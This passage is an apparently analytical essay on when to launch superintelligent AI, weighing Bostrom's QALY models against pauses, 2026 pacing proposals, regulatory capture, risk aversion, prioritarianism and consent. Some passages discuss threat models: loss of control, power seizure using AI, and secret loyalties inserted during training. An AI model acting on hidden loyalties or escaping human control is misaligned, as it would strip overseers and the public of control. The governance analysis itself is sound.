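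A pause that relies on inspecting data centres seems unlikely to reach those limits, though Caplan thought a lasting world tyranny would be much more likely if independent countries disappeared, which a strict global regime might encourage. At Bostrom's death rate, however, an eight-month wait gains less than one QALY, and even a chance of tyranny below 0.1% would cancel that gain. If his standard figures are right, how a pause works matters far more than whether it lasts six months or ten.

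Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. This needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But the leaders are only months apart, so the pause would be short, and one company would decide how everyone's time is spent. A government moratorium could last longer but would carry more of the dangers above, including coups by the government itself. He also describes a modest bargain in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. For someone worried about servitude, this looks like the best of his options, because neither side would have sole control of the most capable system and the agreement would have an end date.

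### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. According to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. Their reason was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

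The signatories mainly fear AI systems that people can no longer understand or control. That fear includes extinction and near misses, but mostly leaves out rulers whose AI obeys them. However, tools that let rivals check activity in each other's data centres would also make it harder to build an army of AI systems in secret, and would reduce the need for harsher controls later.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is more specific. It proposes a law with five elements, which Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) sets out. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks whenever they start training a new model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could block both releases and training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable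 model to help build the next one, for 60 to 90 days according to VandeHei and Allen. They also couldn't train or deploy a model past certain levels of capability without matching progress in safety.

These rules are mainly about loss of control and misuse by outsiders. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's earlier framework, from June, named four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and the automation of AI development. A small group using AI to seize power is not among them. One reason Amodei gives for rejecting a pause is the danger that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That concern is about foreign governments, but a coup could begin inside an American company or the White House.

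The embedded evaluators would still help against a coup. The September essay proposes that they examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, and somebody would have to insert a secret loyalty during training. They would help less against a government that wanted the models to be secretly loyal to it. An ambitious president could even use the power to block training to stop one company's work while letting a friendlier company continue. Allowing a court or legislature to overrule the decision would reduce this risk.

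The wait between models is the clearest attempt to prevent a sudden lead, because it limits the step in which AI turns a small advantage into a large one. It is less clear that the wait adds much safety. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days, though *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it could grow over time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, and thinks the driver should stop instead.

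The arithmetic supports his point about the 14-day wait. He assumes for argument's sake that the dangerous period spans six generations of models. Six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks, during which a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year would drop to 19.5%. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would take a year to a year and a half and lower the risk to 17% or 18%. If safety work instead halved the risk every year, the longer waits would lower it to between 7% and 10%. These figures overstate the benefit of waiting, since a company can do other work on its next model in the meantime. But Anthropic's safety researchers may use the new model during the wait, so those days might be unusually productive.

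Waiting a year or more could also eliminate the American lead over China unless China slowed down too. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If the gap closed, living people might be safer from one dominant power but more exposed to a conflict between two equal ones. Amodei proposes keeping export controls on chips while negotiating with China.

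Comfortable disempowerment gets the least attention. The exception is a memo by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, which VandeHei and Allen describe as a call for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI could be so far beyond human understanding that it was "also beyond our control". Such a limit directly addresses the loss of collective control. On the same day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact under which humans would always control AI. That pact would prevent even a benevolent AI from ruling people, but it would still allow a dictator to command every AI system on Earth, because a human would be in control.

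### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of testing and assessments, but makers of small custom models can't.

If Sacks is right, the law would make a takeover by a few people more likely, because fewer companies could build advanced AI and their owners would face less competition. In the formula, the same rules could lower the yearly chance of extinction but raise the chance of servitude. The charge is therefore serious for anyone who counts harms other than death, and easy to overlook in a calculation that counts only deaths.

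Sacks's description of the plan is doubtful, though. Parekh says the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The June framework covered companies that used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. A firm that adapts a small model for a hospital would be far below those limits. The risk of capture comes more from how the rules might change. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify, and a law expanded to cover those would begin to resemble the one Sacks describes.

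Some people who want regulation have a similar suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants rules but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them. They object to who would control the slowdown, and an independent regulator would answer much of that objection.

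Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of approvals. Under liability, a company pays for the damage its products do. This creates no new authority that a ruler could abuse, and it should work well for harms that leave the victims able to sue. Nobody can sue after extinction, or after a takeover by people who also control the courts. For permanent harms, liability can influence a company only through the smaller accidents that come first.

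### Illness, poverty and oppression during the wait

Anyone who counts the non-fatal harms that launching advanced AI could cause should also count the non-fatal harms people suffer while waiting for it. Bostrom mentions widespread suffering in the present world, but his basic models count each year of life before the launch as a full year, with no reduction for suffering.

Epidemiologists measure illness in years lived with disability. They multiply the number of people who have a condition by a weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for a state as bad as death. The Global Burden of Disease study put the world total for 2017 at about 850 million years, or 0.11 per person. At the same rate, today's 8.2 billion people lose about 900 million years of healthy life annually to conditions they are living with. Back pain, headaches and depression are among the largest causes. The World Health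 Organization estimates that a newborn in 2021 could expect to live 71.4 years, but only the equivalent of 61.9 in good health, a similar loss of 13%.

Poverty and oppression are harder to express in this unit, and adding them to illness would count some suffering twice, because poor people are ill more often. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people were living on less than $3 a day in 2025. The V-Dem Institute, which rates countries' political systems, found that 72% of the world's population lived under autocracies in 2024.

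Without discounting, these harms hardly affect the best launch date, even though they are enormous. On Bostrom's figures, the average person loses an expected 35 QALYs from a year of waiting, because it adds a 2.5% chance of missing a 1,400-year life. In exchange, they get another year of life as it is now. Counting illness lowers the value of that year from 1 QALY to about 0.89, which shortens the optimal eight-month wait by 11 days. If poverty and oppression lowered the average value to 0.5, the wait would be seven weeks shorter.

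Reducing a 5% risk of servitude by a tenth is worth 14 QALYs per person, over a hundred times the 0.11 lost to a year of illness. The difference comes from the assumption that servitude would last 1,400 years.

Present suffering counts for much more if people discount the future. At 3% a year, the same reduction in servitude is worth only about 0.33 QALYs, three times the yearly loss from illness. Including illness then shortens the best wait from 2.6 years to 1.4, and at an average weight of 0.5 it is best to launch now. Advocates of speed who base their case on present suffering therefore need a fairly high discount rate, which also shrinks the benefit of living for centuries.

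A launch would also have to end these harms for them to count in its favour. Illness is the easiest case, since people expect superintelligence to improve medicine more than anything else, but slower development needn't delay every medical advance. Amodei wants to slow down and still believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Bostrom is less hopeful about quick gains from AI short of superintelligence, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach the people who need them.

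Extreme poverty persists even though the world could already afford to end it, so more wealth will help the poorest only if somebody shares it with them. Oppression might get worse, because launching advanced AI could make a regime like North Korea's permanent.

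## Risk aversion, priority for the worst off, and consent

Few people would flip a coin that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. The flip leaves life expectancy unchanged, but Bostrom thinks people might refuse it even if heads also paid $10,000. Adding up QALYs doesn't account for this reluctance. It also counts each one equally, however badly off the person who gets it is, and leaves out whether anybody agreed to the gamble. Bostrom adjusts for risk aversion and argues that priority for the worst off favours speed. Both adjustments have different effects if a catastrophe can be worse than death.

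### Two ways to represent risk aversion

A utility function converts a person's lifetime total of QALYs, x, into a measure of how much that total is worth to them. Bostrom's main function is

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where γ is the strength of the person's aversion to risk, and zero means they are neutral. He uses γ = 0.26, from studies of how people value longer and shorter lives. Doubling x then multiplies its utility by 2^0.74, or about 1.67. Someone with this function would flip the coin only if the chance of heads were above 60%, or if heads multiplied their remaining lifespan by more than about 2.55.

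The function already behaves oddly near zero because its slope there is infinite. The first day of a person's remaining life is therefore worth vastly more than a day added to a long life. In Bostrom's tables, the best wait is 3.1 days when a 20% risk falls by only 0.1% a year. Safety hardly changes in that time. The wait is worthwhile only because people who die in an immediate launch would have had no remaining life, and three days is infinitely more than none in proportional terms. The function is also undefined for negative totals.

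Bostrom's alternative is an exponential function, which he includes as a check on the main one:

u(x) = (1 − e^(−κx))/κ

He sets κ at about 0.004 to match the main function's risk aversion at a total of 65 QALYs, the value of 1,400 years at twice today's quality, discounted at 3% a year. This function works for negative totals. A life worth +65 has a utility of about +57, and a life worth −65 has a utility of about −74, so the bad life counts 1.3 times as much against the gamble as the good one counts for it. Someone choosing between death and a gamble on these two lives would need a 56% chance of the good one to accept the gamble, compared with 50% for someone neutral about risk.

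The table shows the best waits when safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year. The waits for deadly catastrophes are Bostrom's, and the others come from applying his method to a catastrophe that leaves everyone with a life worth −65.

| Attitude to risk | 20% risk, everyone dies | 20% risk, lives worth −65 | 50% risk, everyone dies | 50% risk, lives worth −65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | launch now | 4.6 years | 6.7 years | 13.3 years |
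| Exponential function | launch now | 6.5 years | 7.4 years | 14.5 years |
| Main function | 1.1 years | undefined | 8.4 years | undefined |

Most of the extra delay comes from including the terrible outcome. At a 20% risk, this adds 4.6 years for a risk-neutral person, and risk aversion adds another two years.

Risk aversion matters more when the outcome is worse. A life of 1,400 years at a weight of −10 is worth −326 QALYs after discounting, five times as far from zero as the good life. Its utility is about −670, nearly twelve times as far from zero as the good life's. For the same reason, D, the average value of surviving a catastrophe, is no longer enough for a risk-averse person, who also needs to know how the bad outcomes are distributed. Suppose one catastrophe leaves everyone with −65, while another has a 10% chance of leaving everyone with −650 and otherwise kills them. Both average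 −65, but the expected utility is about −74 for the first and −312 for the second.

The exponential function's own weakness is that it limits gains but not losses. No life, however long and good, can have a utility above 250, while the utility of a bad life falls faster and faster as the life gets longer. Without discounting, and with the same κ, 1,400 years at a weight of −1 would count 270 times as much as 1,400 good years, and tiny probabilities would again dominate the result. Bostrom chose κ for discounted totals, and anyone who drops the discounting should choose a smaller one.

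It is also unclear whether people are averse to risk when every option is bad. In experiments they often gamble to avoid a sure loss, whereas someone with an exponential utility function would accept the loss. Bostrom's estimates of risk aversion come from choices about length of life, so they are a poor guide to how people would compare one century of misery with two.

His method also applies risk aversion to the launch but not to ordinary deaths. Before applying the utility function, it averages over the people who die during the wait. A fatal heart attack a month before a successful launch therefore counts as a small loss shared by everyone, though a risk-averse person should fear that too. Correcting this shortens the waits slightly, from 7.4 years to about 7.1 in the exponential case with a 50% risk.

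### Why priority for the worst off seems to favour speed

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off, even if that person gains no more from it than someone better off would. In Bostrom's example, a rich man who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home might benefit from a hundred-dollar bill as much as a poor man would, but a prioritarian would still give it to the poor man.

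Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier AI launch. Poor or miserable people have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and old or sick people may not live to see a later, safer launch. Under his formula for years of life, with a constant death rate, someone who expects to live ten more years should want to launch immediately at any risk below 48%. Someone who expects to live sixty more years should wait about four years if the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. Giving more weight to the first person makes the best launch date for society earlier.

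Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, so their youth does not give them a reason to wait. The difference in life expectancy outweighs the difference in age. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries.

The old are less obviously worse off than the young, since they have already had more life, but Bostrom doesn't think this weakens their claim. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at thirty, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to fifty. The ten-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived less so far. Bostrom prefers to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, he thinks people now around eighty can expect the shortest total lives, because younger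 people will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people will. He says the pattern in poor countries is unclear because many children there die young.

Bostrom also considers the view that about seventy years is a full life and that further years add little. On this view the best launch date would be much later, because the young could lose their normal lifespan and the old would have little to gain. He thinks the view is plausible only because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might remove. This reply seems right, but it depends on the launch succeeding.

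People also care about one another. An old woman might accept a gamble with her own last years but not with her grandchildren's lives. Bostrom replies that the young also love their parents and grandparents, so these concerns roughly cancel out. He expects a slight shift toward a later launch if a prioritarian gives extra weight to what the old want, including what they want for younger relatives.

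### Priority for the victims

These arguments rank people by how well off they would be without superintelligence, but a launch can leave some people much worse off than anyone is today. An eighty-year-old who dies during a delay has had eighty years of life, while a child killed in a failed launch may have had only six. A child kept alive in torment for centuries would be worse off than either of them. If priority goes to whoever ends up worst off, today's old and poor have the strongest claim only if the launch causes no such harm.

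Priority for the worst off can reverse Bostrom's conclusion, but only if that priority is very strong or life in the terrible outcome is very bad. Suppose a tenth of catastrophes leave everyone alive for 1,400 years at a weight of −1 and the rest kill everyone, so D is −140. At a 20% risk, the person with ten years left would still want an immediate launch unless a prioritarian multiplied the victims' bad years by more than about 14. At a weight of −10, D is −1,400, and a multiplier of about 1.4 would make some delay worthwhile.

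Giving extra weight to the worst off can also change the sign of D when only a few people suffer. In the earlier example of a regime that kept 0.4% of people in camps, the prisoners contributed −56 QALYs to the average, and everyone else, in lives barely worth living, contributed about +70. Weighting the prisoners' years a little over 25% more heavily makes the total negative.

### Prospects and results

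Whether giving priority to the worst off favours speed depends partly on whether that priority is applied to people's prospects or to outcomes. An ex ante prioritarian looks at what each person can expect before the launch and gives priority to those with the poorest expectations. An ex post prioritarian looks at each way the launch could turn out, gives priority to whoever is worst off in that outcome, and then averages over the possible outcomes.

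The LessWrong reader who objected to Bostrom's 97% threshold relied on this difference. If survivors live 1,400 years, a 97% chance that everyone dies gives each person the same prospect as the certain death of a random 97% of people. Each person can expect 42 years in both cases, slightly more than the 40 they would have without a launch, so someone who looks only at average prospects should accept either.

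The reader called the certain killing horrible, even if the victims were chosen at random or in whole groups of family and friends so that nobody lost the people they love. The reader argued that the gamble with everyone's lives is worse, since it will probably leave nobody to have children or continue anything people value. The reader added that Bostrom's more careful models have the same problem. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, then by his formula for years of life, we should launch while the risk is still 32%, and a planned killing of 32% of humanity would be horrible too.

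Bostrom's reply gives good reasons to distinguish the gamble from a massacre, which has unequal results and involves killing people rather than letting technology advance. An egalitarian could even prefer the gamble, because everyone shares the same fate. But being preferable to a massacre doesn't show that the gamble is worth taking.

A prioritarian who judges results needn't prefer either case, because the expected number of people who die young is the same in both. They can still prefer never launching to both. If each person's remaining years are raised to the power of 0.74, as in Bostrom's main function, the highest acceptable risk falls only from 97% to about 93%. Giving priority to the worst off has a larger effect when the result can be worse than death.

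Suppose a launch is certain to give 3% of people 1,400 years of torment, at a weight of −10, and everyone else 1,400 good years. Before anyone knows who the victims are, each person's prospect is worth 938 QALYs, more than twenty times as much as never launching. Yet about 246 million people would be tormented. Many people would refuse a long life on those terms, even if they themselves were unlikely to be among the victims. A calculation based only on each person's prospect can't explain their refusal, and it gives the same result for a 3% chance that everyone is tormented.

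### Who agrees to the operation

In Bostrom's comparison with surgery, the patient can refuse. Kulveit objected that the analysis leaves out the patient's preferences and treats the timing of the operation as a matter for a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that analysis can still help inform it. He added that the processes that decide the outcome for AI will probably not be the most legitimate ones. His reply defends doing the analysis but doesn't assure people that they will be consulted.

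Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the companies, the driver asks his passengers first. Häggström accepts that medical consent can't simply be extended to projects that affect everyone. Giving each person a veto would stop nearly all large projects, and if some people can be overruled, the project no longer has everyone's informed consent. He therefore asks for democratic consent, from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. In his later reply to Bostrom, Häggström suggests a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum, and criticises Bostrom's paper for not discussing consent.

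Delay has no one's explicit consent either. A dying man who would take the gamble has to accept whatever pace others choose. In the comments on Bostrom's post, a supporter of faster development said that blocking a cure for his cancer would harm him just as holding a gun to a surgeon's head would. Another reader replied that the disease harms people, while a delayed cure is a benefit they miss. A patient can sue a factory whose pollution caused the cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before making a discovery.

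The comparison with the surgeon has some force, since a ban stops people who are willing to help. But delay leaves the dying man with the death he already faced, whereas a launch could put a healthy woman in a condition she would never otherwise have faced. Imposing that risk generally requires a stronger justification than delay does, especially if she could end up wishing she were dead.

A majority vote also protects people less against servitude than against extinction. Everyone who votes to risk extinction shares that risk, but a majority who expect to be on the winning side could approve a launch that leaves a minority enslaved. People who vote for a launch and end up enslaved would also have no way to withdraw their consent, whereas a patient who regrets an operation can refuse further treatment.

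### Whether people would take the gamble

Suppose someone can choose between 40 ordinary years and a gamble that offers 1,400 good years but carries a small chance of 1,400 years of torment, with each year of torment weighted at −10. Adding up QALYs favours the gamble if the chance of torment is below about 9%. Many people would presumably refuse at a far lower chance, but there seems to be no survey on this. Häggström guesses that if people were offered life to the age of 1,000 in exchange for accepting even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster, most would think the questioner was on drugs.

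Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might protect people from other dangers. Aaronson calls this limit his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because after 35 releases with a 2% risk each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. We also can't infer from someone's limit for extinction how much risk of torment they would accept.

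Medical studies come closer to the gamble. *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients* (2002) surveyed 226 people aged 60 or over whose life expectancy was limited by cancer, heart failure or lung disease. Participants said whether they would want a treatment if they knew the outcome, and then at different chances of a bad outcome. According to the review *Factors that predict outcome of intensive care treatment in very elderly patients*, 74% of such patients would refuse treatment that left them with severe physical impairment, and 88% would refuse treatment that left them with cognitive impairment. Fewer accepted treatment as a bad outcome became more likely.

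The same review describes a study that asked people aged 65 and over whether they would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest. At first 41% wanted it. After they learned that the chance of survival was 10–17%, the share fell to 22%, and among those aged 86 or older it was 6%. Someone whose heart has stopped will die without resuscitation, so trying it cannot lower their life expectancy. Most still did not want it, perhaps because they feared the treatment or the condition it might leave them in.

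Honeybul and Ho (2016), in *ESICM LIVES 2016*, asked 773 healthcare workers in Western Australia about an operation that can save people after a massive stroke but may leave them severely disabled. Before hearing the detailed evidence, 52.7% said they would consent to it, although only a small minority considered severe disability an acceptable outcome. Many were apparently willing to risk an outcome they considered unacceptable for a chance of a better one. This gives Bostrom some support, although a severely disabled patient can usually expect care rather than cruelty.

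Many old and sick people, whose interests supposedly favour speed, do not want a longer life regardless of its quality. *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used data on 5,373 older Americans with an average age of 77. In scenarios of severe disability or pain, 69% would reject all life-prolonging treatment. *Social and clinical determinants of preferences and their achievement* reports on 138 older people receiving palliative care in London, Dublin and New York. Only 3% considered a longer life more important than a better one, while 54% put quality first and 39% valued both equally. These answers are about life in poor health, so they don't show that the same people would refuse rejuvenation. But they suggest that many would want to know about the possible bad outcomes before accepting a risky cure.

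*Support for AI Development* (2024) found that people who described themselves as less willing to take risks in general were less supportive of further AI development. Support was 0.2 points higher for each additional point of willingness on a scale from 0 to 10. If the people who run AI companies are unusually willing to take risks, they are likely to launch sooner than the public would.

### How long people want to live

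Winning Bostrom's gamble would mean a life many times longer than most people say they want. Pew Research Center (2025) asked 8,750 US adults what age they would choose to live to, and the average answer was 91. 29% wanted to reach 100. In the detailed results, only 5% gave an age of 121 or more, although the form accepted answers up to 200.

An earlier survey, Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), reports that 56% of Americans would not want treatments that slowed ageing and let people live to at least 120, although 68% thought most other people would. According to GMA Network, 38% of the 2,012 people surveyed would accept the treatment.

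The wording of the question matters, however. In National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, 61% of 1,000 US adults said they would pause their biological age if they could, and most cared far more about years without disease than about a longer life. This fits Bostrom's view that people turn down extra decades because they picture themselves being frail. Someone who stayed biologically thirty indefinitely might keep choosing another year without ever wanting to live to 1,400.

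Terrible outcomes matter far more for people who don't want a much longer life, because a captor could still force one on them. Suppose a woman wants only the 40 years she already expects, but thinks a successful launch would make them twice as good. Success is then worth 80 QALYs to her. If every catastrophe would kill her, she should accept a risk of up to 50%. If every catastrophe would instead keep her alive for 1,400 years at a weight of −1, she should accept a risk of at most 2.7%.
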